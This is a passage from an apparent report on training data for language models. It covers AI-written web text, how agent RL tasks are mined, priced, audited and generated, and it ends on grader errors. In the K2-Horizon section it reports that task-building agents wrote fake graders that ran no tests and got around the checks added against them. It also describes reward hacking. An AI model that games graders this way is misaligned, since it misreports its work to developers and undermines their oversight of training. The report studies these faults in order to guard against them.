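These figures cover different uses of synthetic text. Phi-4's training mix was 15% rewritten web text and 40% other synthetic text. NVIDIA's 2.1 trillion tokens are Common Crawl pages rewritten by an Alibaba model. Pleias started from 50,000 Wikipedia articles and generated all the training text for its small, 321-million-parameter model.

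None of these cases involves a model training on its own unfiltered output, and the models trained on large shares of synthetic text are clearly still useful. The comparison is weak evidence about the best share, because the models also differ in size, purpose and the rest of their data. Meta's figure of zero covers only synthetic text that it added on purpose, since any recent web crawl also contains pages that other people wrote with AI.

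### Machine-written text on the web

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of Common Crawl pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They estimate that the share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots taken between 2019 and August 2026, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes using labelled examples and pages from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models.

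The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with 10% of English-language pages from July 2026 showing significant signs of AI authorship. The researchers used one of the same detectors but did not correct for its errors, and they looked for pages that AI had written or substantially edited. The true share therefore depends partly on how much AI editing a page needs to be counted.

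New pages contain much more AI text than old ones. In the Pew sample, more than a third of the pages published after the release of ChatGPT showed signs of AI authorship. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports on a study by the company Graphite, which found that about half of new English-language articles have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025. That share has stopped rising, but the AI-generated share of all pages can keep growing as new articles are added.

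AI text is less common on prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages from the sites with the strongest links from the rest of the web, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites. A developer can therefore avoid some of it by choosing prominent sites. However, quality filters may favor AI text. Ai2 trained its quality classifier partly on conversations with chatbots, so the classifier could give high scores to pages that read like a chatbot's answers.

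Training on these pages also differs from training on a model's raw output, because people can add information when they give chatbots facts to write about, correct the results and decide what to publish. But a page that someone generated from a short prompt and published unread may add only errors.

The effect on the total supply of text is still small. If developers discarded 24% of the effective stock, the forecast exhaustion date would come only about four months earlier. Developers can also keep using older crawls, as Roberts and colleagues did when they limited their original documents to those collected before 2023. But those crawls contain nothing about later events, laws or software, so developers who want a model with current knowledge have to train it on the part of the web where AI text is most common.

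## Why agent training needs tasks, and what a task costs

Developers can stretch their supply of text by repeating and rewriting it, but reinforcement learning (RL) needs tasks, and there is no equivalent of Common Crawl for tasks. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, attributes this difference to what people happened to write down. Wikipedia editors, open-source programmers and users of question-and-answer sites left a public record of knowledge for reasons unrelated to AI, and developers could train language models on it. Nobody kept a similar record of people doing things. Hall writes for Open Athena, which develops open models and would benefit from such a record.

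### The four parts of a task

In Hall's account, a human task happens once. Someone wants something and acts, the world responds, and the goal often changes along the way. RL needs a fixed version of the task that a model can attempt many times from the same starting point, so someone has to rebuild the situation. Hall divides the rebuilt task into four parts: the world (the state of things when the work begins), the intent (what the person wanted), the tools, and the grader. The world and the tools make up the environment, and the intent becomes the instruction.

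When an accountant closes a company's books at the end of the month, the finished accounts survive as a document, but they are not enough to recreate the task. The world includes the ledger, the bank records and a few hundred emails as they stood on the morning of the close, and the ledger has changed since. The manager may have explained part of the intent in a meeting. The tools include commercial software and a telephone. The grader is hard to recreate because an error might surface only in next year's audit, if at all.

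Software is the main exception, because programmers preserve most of this in the course of their work. Version control stores every earlier state of a program, and containers package the program with everything it needs to run. Bug reports record the intent. An agent can run the same tools that programmers use, and automated tests can grade its work. A computer can also discard the agent's changes and start again from the same state. Hall notes that even this record has gaps. The Debian project, which maintains a free operating system, has been trying since 2013 to make its software build identically every time, and it has not finished.

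### How many code changes become tasks

Hall's main example is *SWE-bench* (2023), a set of programming tasks that researchers made from the history of 12 Python projects on GitHub. They collected 93,139 pull requests and kept one only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, and it added or changed tests. This left 11,407 candidates, about one in eight.

The researchers then restored each project to its state before the change, installed it, and ran the new tests before and after applying the human programmer's fix. They rejected a candidate if any step failed or if no test went from failing to passing. They also rejected tasks whose tests called a function introduced by the human fix, since a solver would have no way to know its name. That left 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the original pull requests. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 850 of them. The astronomy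 library Astropy supplied 95 tasks from 9,469 pull requests.

For SWE-bench, people worked out by hand how to install each version of each project. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) used an agent for this and searched GitHub projects in 20 programming languages. The table shows what was left after each step.

| Requirement | Pull requests left | Share of the previous step |
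|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| Linked to a reported issue | 805,598 | 9% |
| Comes from a suitable repository | 583,809 | 72% |
| Installs, runs, and has a test that the fix repairs | 41,349 | 7% |
| Clear description, according to three AI judges | 33,049 | 80% |
| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. Most changes with tests had no linked issue to explain what the programmer wanted, which confirms Hall's point that the missing information may never have existed. Some of the loss also came from a limited budget, which gave the agent only one attempt at installing each repository. It succeeded on about 20% of them. In a separate trial on 103 tasks, the best configuration's success rate rose from 27% with one attempt to 63% with ten.

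Mining tasks this way is cheap. The model calls for installation cost about $1,900 in total, or six cents per finished task, and the test builds took about 26,400 hours of computing time. Badertdinov and colleagues publicly released the 32,079 tasks, along with more than 120,000 others that have machine-written descriptions based on pull requests with no linked issue.

### Faults in the finished tasks

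A task can run correctly and still be unfair. In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 experienced Python programmers to review a random sample of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. According to Hall, the programmers flagged more than two thirds for removal because of vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious faults. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

A later audit found more faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. That is about a sixth of the full set, and the total could be higher because they did not audit the other 362.

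The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task was to produce diagrams that show Python type hints, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the instruction never mentioned. Another 18.8% had tests for work that the instruction didn't mention. In one case, the original pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and the tests checked all three even though the instruction described only one.

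If the reviewed sample was typical, about 675 of the 2,294 tasks would pass the first review, and about 565 of those would also pass the second. That would be one sound task for every 165 pull requests, from projects that the researchers chose because they were popular and well maintained.

OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, the newer set it had recommended as a replacement, and found similar problems. Of the 731 public tasks, an automated analysis flagged 200 as broken, and human reviewers identified 249, or about a third. The Decoder describes one task whose instructions called for one space while the hidden test expected two. It attributes such faults to the fact that programmers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change for colleagues who already knew what it was.

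Automatic checks catch only some of this. Badertdinov and colleagues compared AI judges with human reviewers, and their figures imply that a single judge using the instructions they chose caught only about a tenth of the unclear issues. The finished pipeline should do better, because any one of three judges can reject a task. The group also labelled tasks that were probably faulty. On samples of similar size and language, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the clean tasks within three attempts, but only 4% of those with a suspected fault.

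### Tasks outside software

For other kinds of work, builders have to supply more of the four parts themselves. Barber and Denain describe imitations of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg financial terminal. In the Airbnb copy, an agent might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader compares its choice with the known answer. The copy has to behave like the original for the training to be useful. One researcher told them that many builders use AI to produce buggy websites that agents learn nothing from.

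The wording of the intent also affects how hard a task is. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) gives the example of a set of calendar tasks built by Turing, a data supplier. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instruction gave the exact identifier of each calendar, and about 40% when it described the calendars in ordinary language. Including identifiers makes the grader reliable, but it also makes the task unrealistically easy, because colleagues rarely give them to each other.

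Grading is even harder when the work depends on judgement. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil point out in *Sweatshop data is over* (2025) that a script cannot check whether a model would make an effective lawyer. They conclude that building tasks now requires full-time specialists who spend months on one kind of job, instead of contractors paid by the piece. Their company, Mechanize, employs such specialists and sells what they build.

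Models can be trained on this kind of work. Paper Instruments, which develops models for office work, designed a separate reward for each task in finance, law, consulting and operations. Its *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) reports that RL on these tasks improved an open model by an average of 4.1 points across six benchmarks. The gain is modest, but it suggests that work without an automatic check can still be turned into tasks, though at greater expense.

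### How difficult a task should be

An agent learns nothing from a task that is much too easy or much too hard, even if the task is sound. Many RL methods compare several attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, and one scores 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 1/8, so the successful attempt is 7/8 above average and each failure is 1/8 below it. Training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely. If all eight attempts get the same score, none of them differs from the average, so the comparison provides no information about how to change the model.

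Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and G the number of attempts in the group. All of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the group teaches something with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the grader gives only pass or fail.

| Pass rate of the task | Chance that 8 attempts teach something | Chance that 64 attempts teach something |
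|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |

Larger groups make a given hard task more likely to be useful, but they don't reduce the compute needed to get an informative group. At a 2% pass rate, the agent succeeds once in every 50 attempts on average, whatever the group size. It takes about 54 attempts on average to get one informative group of eight, and about 88 to get one of 64.

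Those attempts can be long. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) gives figures from one day of a training run at Microsoft AI. The median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science, 51 minutes for web research, and 93 minutes for software engineering, where a typical attempt had 249 turns. At that speed, one success on a software task with a 2% pass rate would take roughly 78 hours of agent time, although many attempts can run at once.

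Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A model has less left to gain from a task it usually passes, so the compute is more useful elsewhere. This is a better reason for the upper limit than the formula, because eight attempts at a 70% pass rate still give mixed results 94% of the time.

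If a model's pass rate on a task is zero, the task may be very hard or broken. Builders can check by having a person attempt it without seeing the solution. If the person succeeds, the task is possible, and the model may learn from it later, once easier tasks have improved the model. Interviewees therefore wanted tasks at many levels of difficulty that draw on shared skills.

An average pass rate doesn't show whether a set of tasks has a good mix of difficulties. On a sample of 300 tasks from SWE-rebench V2, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 25.2% of its attempts. If it had the same chance on every task, it would have solved 58% of them at least once in three attempts, but it solved 32.7%. It must therefore pass some tasks nearly every time and fail many others nearly every time, and a model learns little from repeated attempts at either kind.

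Tasks also lose value as models improve. The best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Training tasks of similar difficulty would have gone from mostly useful to mostly too easy in that time. A good simulated application stays useful for longer, because developers can write harder tasks inside it.

### Prices

Barber and Denain's interviews, published in January 2026, are the most detailed public source on what developers pay for tasks. Several of the 18 interviewees agreed on a range of $200 to $2,000 per task. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare.

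Simulated applications cost extra. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that a copy of a website typically sells for about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that a faithful copy of a complex product, such as the messaging application Slack, costs about $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 application adds $1,500.

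Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. One researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, which would buy 150 to 2,500 tasks at the prices above of $200 to $2,000 each. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, which would have cost $5 million to $49 million at those prices. Developers therefore have a strong reason to collect software tasks automatically and spend their money on work that isn't recorded on GitHub.

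A buyer who wants to keep a task from competitors pays about four to five times as much. That is roughly what the seller would earn by selling it to four or five developers, so the premium may just make up for the lost sales.

In interviews, one founder called maintaining quality while scaling the number one bottleneck, and said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Another said that only the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality held back the company's revenue. The interviewees did not describe money as the main limit. Managers have to make sure that contractors do not simply hand in text from a language model. Graders need many rounds of revision to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the intended task. The experience with SWE-bench supports the founders' account, since faults remained after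 three programmers had reviewed each task. Some developers now have models build tasks, but somebody still has to check the results.

### Computing cost per task

A price of $2,000 for one exercise seems high until it is set beside the cost of training on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that an attempt uses 500,000 tokens, that a group has 64 attempts, and that computing costs $15 per million tokens, the price of output from xAI's Grok 4 at the time. One training run then spends

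500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

on each task. Developers usually reuse tasks in several experiments and final runs. With five uses, the total is $2,400.

Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complements, so a developer who spends heavily on one and very little on the other wastes most of the money. They compare a $100 task in a $2,400 training process to cheap tyres on a Ferrari. In August 2025, they predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Most prices were still lower when Barber and Denain conducted their interviews, about halfway through that period.

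The argument supports Mechanize's interests, and its result depends on the inputs. The 500,000 tokens per attempt were a projection. Erdil and colleagues estimated about 100,000 per attempt at the time, which gives $480 over five uses. With 16 attempts per group instead of 64, the $2,400 falls to $600. Customers also pay more for tokens than the tokens cost to produce, though Erdil and colleagues reply that a developer could have sold the same computing capacity to customers.

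The fault rates give another way to estimate what quality is worth. If 27% of tasks are broken, as the automated audit of SWE-Bench Pro found, and each task uses $2,400 of compute, a developer wastes about $660 per task on average, so better checking would be worth up to that amount. The waste would be only about $130 if the developer noticed every broken task during the first run and dropped it. A developer could plausibly notice tests that reject every solution, because all the attempts fail, but would be less likely to notice tests that accept bad work, because the scores look normal.

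Spending on tasks is still small compared with spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. Lambert cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. If these figures are roughly right, the largest developers could pay several times the current price for tasks without greatly increasing their total costs.

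### The suppliers

The older data vendors now also supply experts who write and grade tasks. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Surge AI had revenue of nearly $1 billion a year. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has grown faster. Its gross revenue from AI training reached an annual rate of nearly $1 billion in 2026, up from $550 million in January and at most $10 million a year earlier, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. These totals include other work, such as grading models' answers, and gross revenue normally includes the money paid to contractors. The totals are therefore a better measure of demand for expert labour than of the number of tasks sold.

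More than 35 newer companies specialise in environments. Kourabi and Patel say most have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They also believe some buyers have acquired failed start-ups for their private code, which developers can turn into tasks that no competitor has.

The suppliers learn what their customers plan to train, so customers care who owns a supplier. Scale AI had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, but several developers mostly stopped buying from it after Meta absorbed much of the company. They did not want Meta to see which data they wanted most.

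The large developers buy in different ways. By Kourabi and Patel's account, Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer, and probably hopes that competition will lower prices. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers, spends more, and is building its own staff of experts. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it does not need to pay anyone to imitate them, and it can see how people use them. Kourabi and Patel also think that Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments contributed a lot to their recent models.

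### Developers who cannot buy private tasks

A small developer can download much of the same web text that larger ones use for pretraining, but it has no similar starting point for tasks, because they are traded privately. Hall's argument therefore implies a disadvantage for open models. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes the problem from inside Marin, a project that publishes its data, code and experiments. Feuer reports that very little high-quality RL data is public, and that other small developers buy closed datasets from brokers, which Marin did not do. Marin estimates that its latest model, Snowball, is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The shortage of tasks may explain part of that gap, but Feuer also calls the available open-source RL software immature, and Snowball was the first Marin model to receive serious post-training.

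Hall's claim is weakest for software. The 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench V2 outnumber the GitHub tasks that DeepSeek used for V3.2, and anyone can download them. It is unclear how much a model would learn from them, because Badertdinov and colleagues did not run RL training. Each task also has to fit in a single container, which excludes systems that depend on several services or an outside database.

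Outside software, open developers have made more progress on shared formats than on shared content. OpenEnv is a shared format for packaging an environment so that other people can train on it. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) lists NVIDIA and the data supplier Mercor among the members of OpenEnv's coordinating committee. Prime Intellect, which develops open models, has collected environments from volunteers and used many of them to train its INTELLECT-3 model. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) still lists open-source RL environments among the field's most neglected research questions.

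An open developer with enough money could buy tasks at the lower, non-exclusive price. But if it wanted to publish them, the seller would probably ask for at least the exclusive price, or perhaps refuse, because its other customers could then get the tasks for free.

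## Generating agent tasks and demonstrations automatically

Developers pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for each task they buy, but models can now generate tasks for about a dollar each. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a system that generates tasks for agents that operate desktop software. Each accepted task cost between 93 cents and $1.01, and the system could produce about 35,000 candidates a day with more than 100 workers running in parallel. Buying 35,000 tasks would cost at least $7 million at the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave. Generated tasks would end the shortage if they taught agents as much as expert-built ones.

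### From a pull request to a training task

*K2-Horizon* documents a complete pipeline for coding tasks. It starts from GitHub pull requests, as SWE-bench did, but models do most of the work that people did for SWE-bench. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Rules discard pull requests that only edit documentation, update version numbers or reformat code, and those that come from bots or from repositories with fewer than six stars. A model scores the rest on the substance of the change and on how likely the project is to run. The K2 Team then draws a sample balanced across 17 technical areas.
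2. A program splits each human change into the fix and its tests. A model writes the instruction, then compares it with the tests and removes any names that give away the fix and any requirements that no test checks.
3. An agent copies the repository as it stood before the change, deletes its history so that a solver cannot find the fix there, installs the software it needs and writes the grader. The pipeline accepts the result only if the grader fails on the original code and passes with the human fix.
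4. Another model attempts the task, and a judge reads the trajectory for 18 known faults, such as a missing package or tests that never run. If the instruction and the grader disagree, the pipeline tries to repair them.

About 64,000 environments passed validation. The judge rated 38,000 of them as high quality, and the team used those for RL.

The third step has a weakness because the same agent builds the environment and writes the grader. In early runs, the agent often wrote graders that ran no tests. Some, for example, only checked whether the files from the fix existed. Such a grader still meets the requirement to fail on the original code and pass with the fix. The team added checks for known tricks, but agents got around them, so a separate model now reads each grader and its output to confirm that real tests ran.

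Generating demonstrations also requires choosing which attempts to keep. *Meta-Task* (2026) describes a strict selection process. A strong model made 14,040 attempts at generated command-line tasks. Of these, 5,004 passed every test, and an AI judge kept 3,221, or 23% of the original attempts.

The K2 Team was less strict and also trained on failed attempts, because they still show useful habits such as exploring a repository and recovering from errors. It repeated the successful attempts in the final phase of training.

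Keeping only successes also limits a dataset to tasks that the strong model can already do. To avoid this, the K2 Team reran failed tasks with an adviser model, which has access to the solution and the hidden tests and adds hints to the solver's reasoning without revealing the answer. This raised the share of tasks with a successful trajectory from 54% to 73%.

### Starting from the environment or from the solution

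*What Makes Good Agentic Data?*, a survey from August 2026, represents an item of agent data as

(E, q, τ, v)

where E is the environment, q is the instruction, τ is the trajectory and v is the grader, which some datasets leave out. The survey groups methods by which part they start from and how the other parts depend on it.

In forward generation, a model looks at an application and writes a request, which an agent then tries to carry out. Reverse generation starts from a solution or trajectory and works out a request that it would satisfy. The pull-request pipeline uses reverse generation, since the human fix exists before the instruction.

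The K2 Team also generates search questions in reverse. A program first follows links between Wikipedia articles, and a model then turns the path into a question that names one end of the path and asks for the other. For tool use, the team combines the two directions. A model builds a database and a set of tools, and a program picks a sequence of tool calls in which each result feeds the next. The pipeline then fills the database so that the sequence works, and a model writes a request that matches the sequence.

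The survey evaluates generated data on accuracy, complexity and diversity. Data is accurate if its four parts are consistent with each other and based on real execution. Reverse generation has an advantage here because at least one solution exists from the start, whereas in forward generation a model can easily generate a task that the application cannot do.

But a task with a known solution can still be flawed. A search question may have several correct answers, so the K2 Team looks for every entity that fits the final clue and adds more clues until only one fits. In the team's science tasks, the reference solution and the grader sometimes contained the same wrong formula. The grader therefore passed the reference solution but failed every correct answer, which made the task look extremely hard. The team now also checks each expected answer by substituting it into the original problem.

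A task's complexity is its difficulty for a particular model, and neither direction guarantees it. *Autodata* (2026) describes an agent that writes questions about research papers and revises each one until it separates a strong model from a weak one. The agent averaged 6.59 rounds per accepted question. In 80% of the failed rounds, the question was too easy for the weak model, and in 13% it was too hard for the strong one. A model asked for a difficult question tends to write an easy one, so developers have to measure difficulty by having other models attempt the question.

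Diversity means broad coverage with little redundancy. When the K2 Team ran several agents in parallel to write science tasks from the same source, the agents converged on the same few types of problem. In materials science, most tasks concerned elastic tensors and Debye temperatures until the team assigned each agent its own subfield. For office tasks, a model proposes ways a task could vary, but a separate program draws the values at random, so the model cannot keep choosing the same ones.

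### Planted bugs, simulated tools and agent-built environments

SWE-smith is a dataset of 88,130 coding tasks made by planting bugs in working code instead of looking for existing ones. *Agent Data Synthesis*, a course chapter by walkinglabs, explains the method. One technique is to give a model a working function and ask it to add a bug. Sometimes the model accidentally improves the function or makes a syntax error, which is too easy to find. The dataset includes only bugs that the project's own tests catch. The original code serves as the answer, so nobody needs to find a bug report or a human fix. Tasks from one repository also share a software image, so a thousand of them may take about 1 gigabyte of storage, compared with about 1 terabyte for separate images. However, planted bugs may differ from the ones programmers make.

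For tasks outside software, many online services limit automated requests or fail under heavy use, so developers can have a language model simulate them. The simulator reads the tool's documentation and the calls made so far, then returns a plausible result. K2-Horizon's simulator first checks that the agent supplied the required arguments in the right format. The state of the simulated world is a weak point. When the K2 Team asked models to invent the data behind a tool, the models produced simplistic, one-line versions. The team got richer data by basing it on web searches.

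A model can also simulate the user. The K2 Team removes up to three key facts from a request, so the agent has to ask for them, and a second model answers. The second model runs in a separate session, in which it has the assistant role and the agent has the user role.

Some pipelines build whole applications or desktop settings along with the tasks. The one in *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) accepted 53% of its candidates, and the accepted tasks covered 134 subject areas. To test its five quality checks, the researchers removed one at a time, generated new demonstrations and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them. With all five checks, the model scored 21.6 on tasks like those in its training data. It scored 3.8 without the check for consistent judging, and 3.1 without the check that a task's goal was not already met at the start. Bad tasks therefore seem to harm training more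 than the failed attempts that the K2 Team keeps, perhaps because a failed attempt at a sensible task still contains many sensible steps.

*Simulate to Generalize* (2026) reports detailed yields for tasks with simulated tools. A judge rejected about two thirds of the tasks because they were unsolvable, badly formatted or inconsistent with the pipeline's instructions. The table compares these yields with those of two other pipelines.

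| Source | What the pipeline checked | Number checked | Number kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon* | Validated coding environments | 64,000 | 38,000 | 59% |
| *Simulate to Generalize* | Tasks with simulated tools | 32,009 | 10,509 | 33% |
| *Simulate to Generalize* | Accepted tasks that yielded a good demonstration | 10,509 | 6,265 | 60% |
| *Meta-Task* | Attempts at command-line tasks | 14,040 | 3,221 | 23% |

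When a candidate costs a dollar or less, a low yield matters less than the faults that remain after filtering. For *Agent-R²* (2026), reviewers read 100 office tasks that had passed a pipeline's filters. Fourteen only partly matched the work they were meant to represent. Some, for example, required a descriptive calculation where the work called for a causal analysis. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about a sixth of SWE-bench Verified, which programmers had screened, so generated tasks are not obviously worse. But the two reviews covered different faults, and *Agent-R²* checked its own data.

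### What validation removed from open task collections

In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* announced a release that puts 23 public datasets behind one interface. They contain about 365,000 tasks, of which 198,000 are for software engineering, 28,600 for command-line work and 137,600 for web search. Tasks built from SWE-smith's planted bugs make up about 42% of the software tasks.

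The company validated several of the software datasets by applying each task's reference fix and requiring the tests to pass, with up to ten retries to identify unreliable tests. For some datasets, it also ran the tests on the unchanged code and dropped tasks whose tests passed.

| Dataset | Tasks before validation | Tasks after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
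| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |
| All five | 65,973 | 34,554 | 52% |

Validation and filtering removed nearly half of these tasks. In SWE-rebench V2, much of the loss came from broken but repairable software images that affected whole programming languages. For now, though, the cleaned version is much smaller than the set of GitHub tasks that DeepSeek used for V3.2.

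The total of 365,000 includes all the SWE-rebench V2 tasks that validation removed. It also includes about 6,000 benchmark tasks that developers should not train on because they are meant for testing models.

The company's method cannot find tests that reject correct solutions, because the reference fix always passes its own tests. Such tests were the most common fault in OpenAI's audit. The method also cannot detect a wrong answer in a search dataset, because it needs a reference fix.

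Even so, the cleaned tasks are useful for training. Prime Intellect trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on the Scale-SWE set for two days. During the run, the model solved between 39.8% and 55.4% of evaluation tasks on its first try, with the low presumably near the start.

### More tasks or more varied environments

A large collection can still teach little if its tasks resemble each other. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the value of different kinds of variety by training models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They measured loss as −log p, where p is the agent's success rate on test tasks, and fitted a formula similar to the basic scaling law:

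L = L∞ + A/T^a + B/E^b + C/R^c

T is the number of tasks, E is the number of environments, R is the number of attempts at each task in each environment, and L∞ is the loss that remains with unlimited data. The formula above omits a further term for interactions between tasks and environments.

He and colleagues then split E into the number of distinct repositories, apps or websites, and the number of structural variants of each, which differ in their tools or in how they respond. The table uses the fitted exponents to show how quickly each part of the loss shrinks.

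| What increases | Exponent | Reduction in its part of the loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct repositories, apps or websites | 0.44 | 26% | 5 times |
| Structural variants of each | 0.28 | 18% | 12 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% | About 550 times |

In one direct test on software tasks, researchers held compute constant and kept the number of environments at 64. Replacing 64 variants of one repository with 8 variants of each of 8 repositories raised the success rate on unseen repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%. When there were few environments, adding tasks gave almost no improvement. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) similarly argues that adding tasks to a fixed environment mainly helps the agent generalise within that environment. The K2 Team's coding trajectories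 are an extreme case, with widely varied tasks but every repository in the same folder.

He et al. estimate that a structural variant costs about $4.10 to generate and a task about 18 cents, which makes tasks the better purchase. New repositories or apps give the most improvement per dollar if they cost less than roughly $40 each, but the group thinks a repository with a working grader probably costs more. Another generated trajectory is the cheapest option, at 2 cents, and the least useful. On a 14-billion-parameter model, splitting the budget according to the formula gave a success rate of 51.3%, compared with 42.9% when nearly all of it went into extra trajectories.

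The experiments also suggest a limit on how far generated data can replace real data. He and colleagues found that the success rate fell 5% below that of real data alone when the ratio of synthetic to real data reached about 9.4 for environments, 3.4 for tasks and 1.4 for trajectories. They suggest that synthetic environments hold up best because they are programs, and a computer checks them every time they run. Trajectories that a model samples from itself have no outside check, and model collapse begins the same way. Each ratio comes from a single generation method, and better filters might raise it. The group considers the order of the exponents more reliable than their exact values, and has not tested either on the largest models.

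### Whether a small collection is enough

If variety matters more than volume, a small set of well-chosen tasks might be enough. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), a survey of ways to train agents with little data, gives two practical reasons why that would be useful. Good supervision is expensive, and recorded interactions soon go out of date as the environment changes.

*ProgAgent* (2026) shows how small a usable task set can be. Its pipeline kept 215 tasks, each in environments of four sizes, for 860 versions. A strong model attempted every version eight times, and a task stayed in the set only if the pass rate was above zero and below 80% at all four sizes. The RL run then had 150 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, or 76,800 attempts in all. On average, each version was selected between five and six times.

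This shows that 215 tasks can support a training run, but more tasks might still have helped. The experiment compared ways for an agent to call its tools and used the same tasks throughout. The models had also trained on demonstrations beforehand. Similarly, the K2 Team used only 908 tasks to teach its models to delegate work to other agents, but those models had already trained on millions of other trajectories. Small sets probably work best for adding a narrow skill to a broadly trained model. Getting more from a small set also requires attempting the same tasks more often, which He and colleagues found to be the least effective way to use a budget.

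### Transfer to tasks that people wrote

Training on generated data improves results on tasks that people wrote. Three quarters of the agent trajectories in K2-Horizon's later training stages came from the team's own pipelines. *K2-Horizon* reports that the largest model scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, outperforming four comparable open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The model was weakest on expert-level scientific reasoning, even though the team had generated thousands of science tasks.

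Such scores overstate how well the training transfers to ordinary work, because developers often design their pipelines with a benchmark in mind. The K2 Team modelled its office tasks on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and its data-science tasks on MLE-bench. The Meta-Task researchers compared every generated instruction with the test tasks in Terminal-Bench and found no close matches. This rules out copying, but the generated tasks are still of the same general type as the test tasks.

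Many of K2-Horizon's demonstrations also came from stronger models, including Kimi K3, so part of its improvement is distillation. A developer without access to a stronger model can still generate tasks for RL, but the results then depend on the grader. The K2 Team's science pipeline therefore keeps only problems with a definite answer that a program can check, and rejects those that call for proofs, opinions or answers in prose.

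Automatic generation has made ordinary coding tasks plentiful, even after strict validation. Elsewhere, the shortage is now in the material that tasks are built from. For one set of office tasks, the K2 Team downloaded 1.29 million documents and spreadsheets from GitHub repositories, and only about a fifth suited any of its 57 templates for professional work. People chose to publish these files alongside code, so they rarely include the ledger, bank records and emails behind an accountant's month-end close. Replacements generated by a model are guesses at what the real records contain.

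## What faulty training data does to agents' reliability

Some faults get past every check that developers run on tasks and text. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of grader errors in RL and concluded that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that a model can learn to trigger may leave it worse than before training.

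### Graders that accept wrong work

Suppose an agent gets a hard task right in 5% of its attempts, and the grader passes all of those and 2% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 are right and pass. Another 950 are wrong, and 19 of them pass too. Training therefore rewards 69 attempts, of which 19, or 28%, are wrong. In general, the wrong share is

(1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + p)

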